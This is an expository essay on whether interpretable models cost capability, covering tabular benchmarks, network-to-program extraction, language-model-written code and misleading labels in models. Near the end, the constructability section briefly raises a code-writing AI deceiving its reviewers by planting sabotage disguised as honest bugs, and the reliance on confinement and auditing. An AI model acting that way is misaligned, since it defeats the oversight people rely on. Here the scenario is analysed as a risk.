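The Rashomon argument gives conditions under which a restriction is cheap. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, cover the expensive cases as well. They don't define interpretability. They assume only that someone can judge each model readable or not without looking at the training data, so that demanding interpretability means searching a subset of the original models. They then split the error of a trained model in two:

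$$\text{error} = \text{approximation error} + \text{estimation error}.$$

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Estimation error is the extra error that arises when training on limited data picks a worse model from that class. Restricting the class to readable models can never reduce approximation error, because the larger class already contained the best readable model. It can reduce estimation error, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit noise in the data. The restriction helps if it reduces estimation error by more than it increases approximation error.

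Suppose the best possible sepsis network is wrong about 8% of patients and the best readable model about 12%. Trained on 300 patients, the network might be wrong about 17% and the readable model about 14%, so the constraint reduces errors. Trained on 300,000 patients, their error rates might be 8.5% and 12.1%, so the constraint adds 3.6 percentage points of error. A seller who reports a tie from a small trial has therefore not shown that the two models would still tie if trained on more data.

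Dziugaite and colleagues also show that a good readable model can exist and still be impractical to learn. For example, a rule might raise an alarm if any of three checklists is fully satisfied. No known algorithm learns such rules efficiently in that form, and an efficient one would imply that every problem with easily checked answers has a fast randomised solution, which few theorists expect. Yet the same rule can be expanded into a long list of requirements, each satisfied by any one of three conditions, and a computer can learn that version in reasonable time. For three checklists of five conditions each, the long version has up to 125 requirements.

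Both versions give the same answer on every input, so the longer one contains no extra knowledge and is only easier to find. When a team fails to find an accurate readable model, then, one may still exist that the search missed. Rudin concedes that these searches are often computationally hard, but thinks the effort is worthwhile when decisions are important.

### Benchmarks on tables of data

Recent comparisons measure the loss on tabular data. Several include the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each input and a small grid for some pairs of inputs, then adds up the values from these curves and grids. A user can look at each curve. The black-box models in these comparisons are usually LightGBM and XGBoost, which add up the outputs of many decision trees.

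In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) tested six methods on 24 real datasets and 16 artificial ones, choosing each method's settings without access to the test data. Each method was scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the real datasets, LightGBM averaged 0.909, and the EBM and XGBoost both averaged 0.908. Three compact methods, which use rules or short patterns, averaged between 0.898 and 0.900, so they misranked roughly one more positive-negative pair in every hundred.

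The EBM needed a large model to achieve its near-tie. On the real datasets it averaged 2,278 table entries, compared with 3,051 tree endings for LightGBM and about 135 rules or patterns for the compact methods. Although each entry is readable, few people would read them all.

In Krishnamoorthy's significance tests across all 40 datasets, one of the compact methods did not differ significantly from LightGBM (corrected p = 0.13), although it lost on 26 datasets and won on 13. This result does not establish a tie, because 40 datasets were too few to settle whether the two methods perform equally well.

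TabArena is a larger contest, with 51 datasets and a leaderboard that anyone can challenge. It ranks methods by Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. As *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains, a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of the time, and the default version of a method called random forest is fixed at 1,000. Elo counts wins without regard to their size, so TabArena also reports *improvability*, the percentage by which the best method on each dataset would reduce a given method's error, averaged over the datasets. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the leaderboard as it stood in autumn 2026, with 99 entries. Four of them show the pattern:

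| Model | Form | Elo (95% interval) | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | pretrained network | 1,957 (1,858–2,118) | 4% |
| LightGBM, tuned | many trees | 1,368 (1,342–1,393) | 18% |
| EBM, tuned | curves and small grids | 1,220 (1,178–1,267) | 21% |
| Linear model, tuned | weighted sum | 949 (832–1,017) | 35% |

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM about 70% of the time, but their improvability figures are much closer. If each had an error of 10%, switching to the best method would reduce that error to 8.2% for LightGBM and 7.9% for the EBM. The linear model is clearly worse than both, so the choice of readable form matters at least as much as whether the model is readable at all.

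The gap between the EBM and the top model is more serious. Kumo-Tabular is a *tabular foundation model*, a network pretrained on a huge number of tables that reads a new table's labelled rows and predicts the rest without further training. It should beat the EBM about 99% of the time. These networks are recent. The highest Elo in the first leaderboard, from *TabArena* (2025), was 1,569, and by November 2026 the leader was just under 2,000, according to figures in *Seldon TFM family* (2026). Ratings from different pools of entrants are only roughly comparable, but a readable model that matched the best black box in 2018 now has a stronger one to match.

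However, a foundation model uses more data and computation than an EBM. Cheng and colleagues used roughly 2,700 to 3,500 GPU-hours to pretrain theirs on artificial tables, while an EBM in Krishnamoorthy's tests took about two seconds to fit. A hospital choosing a model should still count the whole gap, because it can download the pretrained network. But LightGBM is the fairer comparison for estimating how much capability is lost to the readable form itself, since it is trained only on the table being modeled.

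The answer also changes with the choice of datasets. On TabArena's 13 regression datasets, where the task is to predict an amount, tuned XGBoost scores 1,422 and the tuned EBM 1,105. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports the reverse order on regression tasks from another collection, the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. However, its EBM had help from a foundation model, which chose the pairs of inputs that got a grid. The finished EBM still consists only of curves and grids, so an unreadable network can apparently help find a readable model without being part of it.

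*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets from the Penn collection. It included no black-box models, so its results can't show how much capability is lost by requiring interpretability. For classification, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's properties didn't predict which method would do best, so finding out whether an interpretable model is good enough means trying several. Methods that search for small models took significantly longer to train. The paper also describes *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) as strong evidence against a trade-off between performance and interpretability, though that comparison covered mainly additive models like the EBM.

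### A language model with linear neurons

Language models with readable structure have usually been less efficient. For instance, the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues need far more computation than ordinary models of equal capability. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, June 2026) introduced a design that appeared to avoid this inefficiency. It changes the *feedforward layers* of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Researchers think these layers store much of a model's knowledge. They alternate with *attention* layers, which move information between words.

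In Schug's version, each feedforward layer has a very large pool of neurons and a *gating network* that chooses a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The chosen neurons have no ReLU or similar function. If $z$ is the layer's input, each neuron $i$ has a list of input weights $w_i^{\text{in}}$ and a list of output weights $w_i^{\text{out}}$, and the layer computes

$$\sum_{i \text{ chosen}} g_i \, w_i^{\text{out}} \, (w_i^{\text{in}} \cdot z),$$

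where $g_i$ is the strength the gating network assigns to the neuron. The layer runs several such selections side by side, with eight neurons in each. Once the gating network has chosen, the rest is multiplication and addition, which ordinary linear algebra can analyse.

Choosing neurons from a huge pool would normally be slow, so the gating network gives each neuron a pair of coordinates and scores the coordinates separately. A pool of a million neurons then needs about 2,000 scores instead of a million. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the feedforward weights were active for any one token.

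Schug compared this design with two ordinary feedforward layers and two existing designs that also activate only part of the network. At each of four computing budgets, from $10^{17}$ to $6 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, Schug trained models of several sizes, up to four billion parameters, on the same text. Schug then compared the best model of each type by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 18 means that a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. Schug reports that the new layers improved perplexity across the budgets. Adding a ReLU or a similar function to the neurons made perplexity worse, raising it from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1 at the largest budget.

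Here, a more restricted neuron came with better prediction at equal compute. But the models didn't become smaller. Their advantage comes from having more weights for each operation, and the constraint limits how many are active at once, not the total. The model as a whole also remained nonlinear. Schug concludes that the choice of neurons is enough to supply the nonlinear processing that the ReLU used to provide. The complexity therefore seems to have been relocated. The neurons are simpler, but understanding the model now requires explaining why the gating network chose them, which is harder.

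The result also has practical limits. Training times can differ even when the amount of arithmetic is the same, because current chips are built for dense calculations. The largest amount of computation tested was tiny for a commercial model; training GPT-3 took about 50,000 times as much.

Schug ran the interpretability test at a much smaller scale still, on a separate four-layer model trained on simple stories for young children. Tokens with similar roles tended to get similar selections of neurons. Names clustered together near the pronouns, and the selection for "dog" resembled those for other animals. But the nearest matches for "wore" had no apparent connection in meaning.

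Schug then tested whether the selections affect what the model predicts. Given the start of a sentence about a turtle, the model should continue with "slow". Schug replaced the turtle's selection of neurons with one from a sentence about a different noun, and measured how far the prediction moved towards that noun's adjective. The effect was moderate, and Schug suggests that other parts of the network also hold the facts. The result shows that the selections affect the model's predictions, but not that a person could use them to predict its output. The attention layers remained as dense as before. No one has yet shown that the larger models, which did well on perplexity, are easier to understand.

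### Why tables say little about text and images

A simple model loses the least accuracy when the inputs are few and meaningful and the outcome depends on them one or two at a time. It also loses little when chance decides much of the outcome, or when there are too few examples to train a more complex one. Predicting arrest from age and past offences meets most of these conditions. On Krishnamoorthy's artificial datasets, the compact methods that look for pairs of inputs did worse when the answer depended on three or more inputs together.

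Recognising a bird depends on thousands of pixels together, and no single pixel means anything on its own. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, and claims only that designers can build some forms of interpretability into deep learning models without losing accuracy.

Larger language models keep predicting text better than smaller ones, although the noise argument might suggest that a simple model would do, since nobody can predict the next word of a novel with certainty. The analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues suggests why larger models do better. Schug's training collection contained 627 billion tokens, and with so much data there is little estimation error for a restriction to reduce. That leaves approximation error, because a short list of rules can't approximate everything that helps to predict text.

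People created the columns of a table before training began, as they did the heavily processed inputs that Lipton described. Someone decided to count prior offences, defined what counts as an offence, and entered the number. A photograph has no such columns, so a concept bottleneck model has to get them from an image network that no one has interpreted.

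## Turning a network into rules or code

The readable models in those benchmarks learned directly from data. In *model extraction*, a designer instead tries to keep a network's capability by training a readable model to imitate it. The designer trains the network in the ordinary way, runs it on many inputs, records its outputs, and fits a decision tree, rule set or program to them. If the copy agrees with the network often enough, the designer uses it in place of the network.

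Unlike post-hoc explanation, this approach discards the network, so complexity can't stay hidden there. But the rules or code that replace it may be less capable, may be very large, or may depend on inputs from another system that no one has examined.

Agreement is usually the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A buyer needs to know both agreement and accuracy, because one doesn't determine the other. If a sepsis network is right about 90% of patients and a tree agrees with it on 95%, the tree's accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on which model is right when they differ.

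### Copying a game player into a tree

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every situation, such as moving the paddle up or down in the video game Pong. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that copies a network's policy into a decision tree. The main aim was to let software prove properties of the tree, and readability was secondary.

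Copying a player is harder than copying a classifier, because a player's moves affect which situations come next. A tree trained only on the network's games will sooner or later make a small mistake, reach a position the network never reached, and have no example to follow. An older algorithm, DAGGER, handles this by letting the current tree play. It records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, adds those answers to the training data, fits a new tree, and repeats the process.

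VIPER keeps this loop but gives more weight to the situations where a mistake is expensive. It uses the network's estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The weight of a situation is

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected reward if the network chooses the action. When the ball is far away, every move is about equally good and the weight is close to zero. When one wrong move loses the point, the weight is large. A small tree can then spend its few questions where they matter.

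On Pong, VIPER produced a decision tree with 769 nodes (384 questions and 385 leaves) that matched the network's perfect score of 21. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to reach that score. A VIPER tree with 127 nodes scored 20, so the last point took another 642 nodes. For balancing a pole on a moving cart, a tree with a single question was enough. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

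So the Pong tree lost no measured capability, and its makers could discard the network. But the network had played from raw pixels, while the tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, that other software had extracted from the image. The tree therefore replaced the network's choice of moves but not its image processing. Little complexity can have moved into that step, because finding a ball on a plain background is easy. Much more could move there in a self-driving car, where finding pedestrians would be most of the problem.

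Later critics mostly objected to the size of VIPER's trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that they don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) pointed out that VIPER's deep trees aren't simulatable in Lipton's sense, even though anyone can trace a single move. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) still extracts a tree from a network, but then prunes it in explicit steps so that a reader can follow how the small tree came from the large one.

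### Recovering a program from the network's insides

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a fully automatic method that turns a trained network into Python code. Unlike VIPER, MIPS uses the network's internals. The networks in the paper were *recurrent*, meaning that they read a list one element at a time and carry a few numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next.

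MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task with perfect accuracy. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, and random starting weights usually lead to a messy set, so MIPS then converts the weights to a standard form and rounds those that are almost whole numbers. Next it collects the hidden states. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 of these states fell into four tight clusters, which is what two bits would produce. One bit was the digit to output and the other was the carry. This reduced the network to a small look-up table, and MIPS searched for the shortest formulas that reproduced it. The resulting program performs ordinary column addition in binary, and its few lines fully replace the opaque network.

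MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, saw examples of each task and wrote correct programs for 30, but missed 13 of those MIPS solved. MIPS's failures are more informative than this now-dated comparison. Sometimes noise in the network put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted it. Other times the network stored continuous quantities instead of bits or whole numbers, as it did when reporting the most frequent number so far. Michaud and colleagues had also left out every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the benchmark contained only networks that had found an exact solution.

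Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extended the idea to transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages for describing what transformers compute. Their method first translates the whole network into a RASP program. The program behaves identically to the network as long as one kind of layer can be replaced by a simpler version, but it is far too long to read because it has separate lines for the many paths information can take through the network. The method then prunes whatever has little effect on the output and replaces learned tables with standard operations where it can.

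Huang and colleagues translated a one-layer network and a four-layer network into code. Both networks find the most frequent character in a string. The first became 56 lines and the second 16,201,616. Pruning redundant code reduced both programs to three lines, which count the characters and output the most common one.

Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of fewer than 50 characters and tested them on strings of up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, they obtained networks that still worked on the longer strings and could decompile them, but they could not decompile the networks that failed on longer strings. On a set of artificial languages, such as strings of balanced brackets, decompilation worked for 9 of the 14 networks that handled longer strings and for none of the 3 that didn't. It seems that a network that has learned a general rule often contains a short program, while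 one that relies on many special cases usually doesn't.

The short programs are a little less complete than they look. Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network on at least 90% of inputs. A single line can also call a learned function that no standard operation could replace. The program for sorting numbers has one such function, a small neural network that counts as one line. Huang and colleagues worked out its role by inspecting its behaviour on twelve sample inputs.

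*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test done under unusual conditions at the Alan Turing Institute in November 2026. The network, which plays the game Breakout, had not been trained. Instead, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written its weights directly. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then separately translated the network into Python by analysing the weights, without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also showed that the network predicts where the ball will land and ignores the bricks.

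This was easy because the network had been a program from the start. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, whereas ordinary training leaves nearly all weights nonzero. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on new games, Astra could identify from the weights where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it inferred that the player collected moles by stepping on them, when the player had to stand still to hit them.

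Astra also did badly when there was no obvious program to write. The networks it wrote by hand to recognise handwritten digits were right about 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit was right 82% of the time, and a trained network of the same shape was right 97% of the time. Astra was writing networks rather than extracting programs from them, but the result suggests why the successes so far come from addition, sorting and simple games.

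### The same function in different forms

An extracted model can be fully explicit and still be too large to be useful to a reader. But its size depends heavily on the form the designer picks, as two standard examples show.

The *parity* of a list of bits is 1 if the list contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. One line of code can compute it by adding the bits and taking the remainder after dividing by two. A decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves to do this for ten bits, because every path through the tree must test all ten. If a path skipped a bit, flipping that bit would change the parity but not the tree's answer. A tree for 20 bits needs more than a million leaves.

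The *majority* of 15 yes-or-no inputs is yes if at least eight of them are yes. A clinic could apply this as a checklist, with one point per symptom and an alarm at eight points. Now suppose the clinic wants plain rules instead, each a list of conditions that must all hold, with an alarm if any rule applies. It would need one rule for every way of choosing eight symptoms from 15:

$$\binom{15}{8} = 6{,}435.$$

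No shorter set of plain rules would work. Two patients with different sets of exactly eight symptoms share at most seven. A rule that covers both patients can only require the symptoms they share and the absence of symptoms they both lack, so it would also wrongly raise the alarm for a patient with only the shared symptoms. Each of the 6,435 combinations therefore needs its own rule. A decision tree is even larger, with 12,870 leaves.

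No form is best for every function. The points system that handles majority can't compute the parity of even two bits, because if either bit alone earns enough points for a yes, both together do too, and parity requires a no. So a report that a network "needs 6,435 rules" may only mean that someone chose the wrong form. To allow for this, MIPS writes a function of bits as plain rules, also tries a formula based on the number of ones if the order of the bits doesn't matter, and returns whichever is shorter.

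A model can also look small because the computation was done earlier, in producing its inputs, as with the loan rule that used a credit bureau's risk score. A decision tree can compute parity with a single split if the data has a column for whether the number of ones is odd.

Two Python programs for the same task can also be about the same length but differ greatly in readability. Michaud and colleagues give two that MIPS extracted for summing the last five numbers in a list. Without the step that simplifies the weights, the program repeatedly adds and subtracts five variables that start at values such as 198 and 483. With that step, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them up, so a reader can see how it works.

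*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes measuring the interpretability of policies by how much time and memory they take to run, since studies with human readers are expensive. It found that these measurements are meaningful only when all the policies are first translated into a common language. Translation makes comparisons fairer, but time and memory are still proxies for how well a person can understand a policy.

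Short code, like the short recipe for training a chess network, can be easy to read without making its decisions understandable. *An Analogy for Interpretability* describes a program that plays perfect chess by working backwards through every possible game. The program can be explained in a paragraph, but the reason for any one move depends on an astronomical number of positions. There are 8,902 ways to play the first three moves alone. No existing computer could run this program, but the decisions of ordinary software are also hard to understand whenever a short loop performs millions of steps.

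### Agreement on familiar and unfamiliar data

A high agreement figure applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, examined what happens on other inputs. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. An attention layer compares lists of numbers to find the relevant earlier bracket, and they simplified these lists with methods common in interpretability research. They didn't extract rules or code, but extraction methods rely on similar simplifications, such as MIPS's clusters.

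When Friedman and colleagues reduced the lists to four dimensions, the simplified model almost exactly matched the original's predictions on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained nearly perfect, while the simplified model often differed from it. The simplification had kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed only for new arrangements.

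A different simplification, which made the attention layer use only the most relevant bracket instead of a weighted mixture, erred in the other direction. It matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on strings nested more than ten deep. That is welcome if the simplified model will replace the original, but it would mislead someone who kept the original running and used the simplified model to predict its failures. How closely the two models need to agree therefore depends on which one will be used to make decisions.

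Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models that complete computer code. The models were trained on Java, and the simplified versions matched them better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The match was worst when the code reused an earlier name. In those cases, simplifying one component cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java produced no such gap, perhaps because code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. The models were all small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit at once could widen the gaps.

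Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to extract a 31-node tree from a network that played a toy version of Pong. The tree played perfectly in testing, but a formal check found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Extraction had introduced this fault. The original network didn't have it, though it may have had others that nobody could find. Because the tree was readable, the researchers could locate the bad decision and fix it by adding one question.

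Random testing has a similar weakness. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) studied game simulators written by language models, which a planning algorithm uses to search for good moves. The usual check compares the simulator's predictions with the real game during random play. A simulator could pass this check and the planner using it could still lose, presumably because random play seldom reaches the positions where a rare rule decides the game. A hospital that replaced its sepsis network with a tree should compare the two on rare combinations of symptoms and on patients from other hospitals, because average agreement over last year's patients would mostly reflect easy cases.

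### What people do with a readable model

Even a small, accurate and fully explicit model is useful only if people can do something with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments, in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

The model was a weighted sum of an apartment's features. Some participants saw a version with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some could see the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and nearly all the same predictions, so a difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

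In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model were the worst, behind even people who saw no weights, so transparency made that model harder to predict.

Transparency didn't lead people to follow the model more closely when it was right, and it made them worse at noticing a serious mistake. The mistake was the model's price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which was far too high because the model valued the third bathroom as highly as the first. Participants who could see the model's weights stayed closer to that price than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels,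 gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the harmful effect disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd apartment. To test this, they told some of the 800 participants in the fourth experiment that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Transparency again made people worse at correcting the price if they weren't warned, but it had no significant effect if they were. This fits their explanation, although the experiments didn't measure distraction directly.

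The results come from non-experts using one kind of model for one task, and a doctor who used the same model every day might do better. They also don't count against readable models in general, because the researchers designed the odd apartment by reading the weights and seeing that the model would overvalue bathrooms. Reading the model helped people searching for its faults in advance, but not people pricing one apartment after another. A claim that a model is interpretable should therefore specify who will read it and for what purpose.

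### Code written by a language model

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly asked language models to write the readable model. This differs from the usual procedure because the language model draws on what it has learned from text, and nobody has to extract anything from its weights. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) repeatedly gave a language model labelled examples and asked for the next rule in a rule set. The resulting rules performed as well as the best specialised algorithms on tabular data and often better, especially with few examples, and they performed much better on text.

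*AutoHarness* (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, write complete Python programs for playing 16 one-player text games, with up to 256 rounds of revision. The programs then played without any language model. Against GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, a much stronger model at the time, they won in three games, tied in eight and lost in five. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while testing GPT-5.2 with and without extended reasoning cost about $640. Any information in Gemini that wasn't written into a program could no longer affect play, so much of the model's machinery was unnecessary at run time for these games.

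A model made of rules or code can still be very large. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) combines decision trees with features that a language model writes as code. One of its chess models can use up to 50,000 lines of that code. At five seconds a line, reading all of it would take about 70 hours, not including the time needed to understand how the trees combine the features.

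A program can run without its author, but it doesn't include the author's reasons for writing it that way. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) used a language model to write Python rules about company founders, kept those that passed statistical tests, and combined them in a weighted sum. The system did better than GPT-4o and several later models on its benchmark, although only 37.5% of its positive predictions were correct. Every prediction can be traced to specific facts about a founder. But if a rule favours founders with more than seven years of experience, the code doesn't show why the cutoff is seven rather than five, or why experience seemed worth checking.

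The cutoffs in an ordinary decision tree have no deeper justification either, but their origin is known. The algorithm picked the cutoff that best separated the training examples, and anyone with the data can repeat the calculation. A language model's choice of seven might come from the examples it was given, from training text about hiring, or from training text about some of the founders in the test. In the last case, the rule would perform better in testing than on new founders. No hidden computation affects the output, so this isn't relocation in the strict sense, but the information about when the rule should stop applying stays in the language model.

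A reader can recover part of that knowledge by experiment. If changing seven to six or eight makes little difference, the exact number was probably arbitrary. If it makes a large difference, someone should find out why before relying on the rule. Testing the rule on founders who became known only after the language model's training ended would show whether it depends on hindsight.

A 2024 proposal called *constructability* is to build entire AI systems this way. Language models would write ordinary code in small changes, and people and automated tests would check each change before it was added. The system could at first include small neural networks for narrow tasks, which code would gradually replace. The proponents' favourite precedent is the chess program Stockfish. Before it adopted a neural network in 2020, its Elo rating rose by more than 700 points while its code stayed at about 14,000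 lines.

Their own prototype was much less successful. It recognised flowers by combining small networks for parts such as petals, and it scored 76% on a test set where guessing would have scored 50% and a single small network scored 92%. The proponents had to sort the image fragments by hand because language models were too unreliable at it. They acknowledged that the approach depends on whether plain code can match neural networks on such tasks, and guessed that a very capable system might need 100 million lines of code.

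Byrnes had argued that nobody could write out by hand the millions of facts such a system would need. Language models weaken that objection because they could write the facts, but people would still have to check them. One critic of constructability cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does something harmful. Sabotage can look like an honest mistake, so the critic concluded that reviewers could be sure of catching all malicious code only if they could catch every bug. Strict limits on the code would help, such as requiring every loop to have a fixed maximum length. Another critic asked for a demonstration on text instead of images, starting with a very small language model that writes children's stories. The proponents adopted the working assumption that the AI writing the code would not deceive its reviewers, and relied on confining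 that AI and auditing what it wrote.

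## Checking what the labels refer to

A rule list, graph or program is much easier to read when its parts have names such as "rain" or "red light". But a computer performs the same calculation whatever the names are, so a name can be wrong without changing the output. Measuring the model's accuracy or size won't reveal the mistake.

### A graph without its names

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, makes this point with a causal graph in which the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, and these affect whether a sidewalk is wet and therefore slippery. The graph looks easy to understand because it matches what people already know about sidewalks. But the same arrows and code could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Replacing every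 name with a random string would leave the mathematics unchanged, but a reader would no longer know what the five nodes and five arrows represented. Much of the apparent understanding therefore came from the reader.

Wentworth accepts that a causal graph was never meant to connect its names to real objects, but thinks interpretability is about making that connection. When researchers find a neuron that responds reliably to trees, they have learned what the neuron stands for. To learn the same about a node called "tree", they would have to ignore the name and investigate what activates the node, just as they would for a neuron. Wentworth thinks people are no better at doing this for graphs than for neural networks. It may even be lucky that deep learning is winning, because nobody assumes they know what an unlabelled neuron means.

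Byrnes accepted the point about names but thought the title went too far. If a probabilistic model solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and a deep network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to study, because a person can vary each parameter and watch what happens. If the parameter counts are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model is readable in practice. Byrnes expected any model with broad knowledge of the world to be at the large end, for the reasons behind his dilemma about learned facts. He suggested a milder title saying that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too.

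Another commenter objected that a graph limits what a system can compute, even if its nodes have no names. If researchers took a neural network apart and found it running a known procedure for calculating probabilities on a huge graph, they would call that great progress, even if they couldn't read the graph. A designer who starts with the graph knows this from the beginning. This is an advantage, and it resembles the known format that one of Byrnes's readers proposed, but a reader who knows how the nodes interact still doesn't know what they stand for.

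A researcher in probabilistic programming gave examples of large models that people understand: the Unity game engine, Pixar's software for simulating light, and GLEAMviz, which simulates the worldwide spread of epidemics. Like Wikipedia, they are usable despite being too large to hold in mind. However, people wrote these simulators, and a commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that a fair comparison has to be between two learned models. Another commenter added that nobody would label every node in a graph with a billion nodes. A language model could now write those labels, but they would need checking too.

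The names in a simulator are fairly reliable because a programmer decides what each variable will hold, such as the number of infected people, then writes code to calculate it and can test that code separately. Training often has no such step. One commenter described this as the difference between optimising each piece for a job that people have defined and optimising the whole system end to end. If training rewards only the final answer, any internal value that leads to the right answer is good enough, whether or not it matches its name.

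### Names and reasons in older programs

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about the same habit in programs written by hand. He called the names "wishful mnemonics", which the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explains as names for what a programmer would like the program to do, not for what it does. According to the passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needed to be shown, and is the person most likely to be fooled. McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. *Truly Part of You* repeats another of his examples, in which a program seems to know something about happiness if it records happiness as a kind of STATE-OF-MIND, but much less if it records it as a kind of G1073.

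Names can also be accurate while the rules that use them leave out most of what an expert knows. William Clancey found this in MYCIN, a medical *expert system* of the 1970s, meaning a program that applies rules collected from human experts. MYCIN diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics. Clancey tried to use its rules to teach medical students, and found that the program could list the rules it had applied but couldn't justify them. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, analyses several of these rules. One of them, Rule 535, has five conditions:

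1. The infection is meningitis.
2. The only evidence is circumstantial.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, MYCIN concludes that the bacterium may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (with a certainty of 0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

The order of a rule's conditions matters in MYCIN because the program checks them from top to bottom, applying other rules or asking the user to settle any that are still unknown. Rule 535 therefore makes MYCIN establish that the patient has meningitis, and then what kind, before it considers particular bacteria. This order follows a diagnostic strategy of starting with broad categories and narrowing them down, but no rule states that strategy. Moving the third condition to the top would leave the rule logically the same, since its conditions are joined by "and", but MYCIN would then try to classify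 the meningitis before establishing whether the patient had it.

The fourth condition stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. It looks like a medical fact about age, but it relies on the social assumption that children aren't alcoholics, which Clancey notes is only usually true. The rule also omits the medical reason for the fifth condition. Alcoholics have weaker defences against infection and can breathe in secretions from the mouth and throat, which carries bacteria into the lungs. From there, the bacteria reach the membranes around the brain through the blood.

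By contrast, the order in which MYCIN tries whole rules reflects only the order in which people entered them. So a reader who sees that MYCIN asks about crowded housing before alcoholism can't tell from the rules whether a doctor had a reason for this. (There was none.)

Missing reasons matter most when a rule shouldn't apply. MYCIN has a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but the rule omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this may prescribe it anyway if the infection could kill the child, but the rule gives MYCIN no basis for making the exception. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that this simple rule first made the problem puzzling in 1975.

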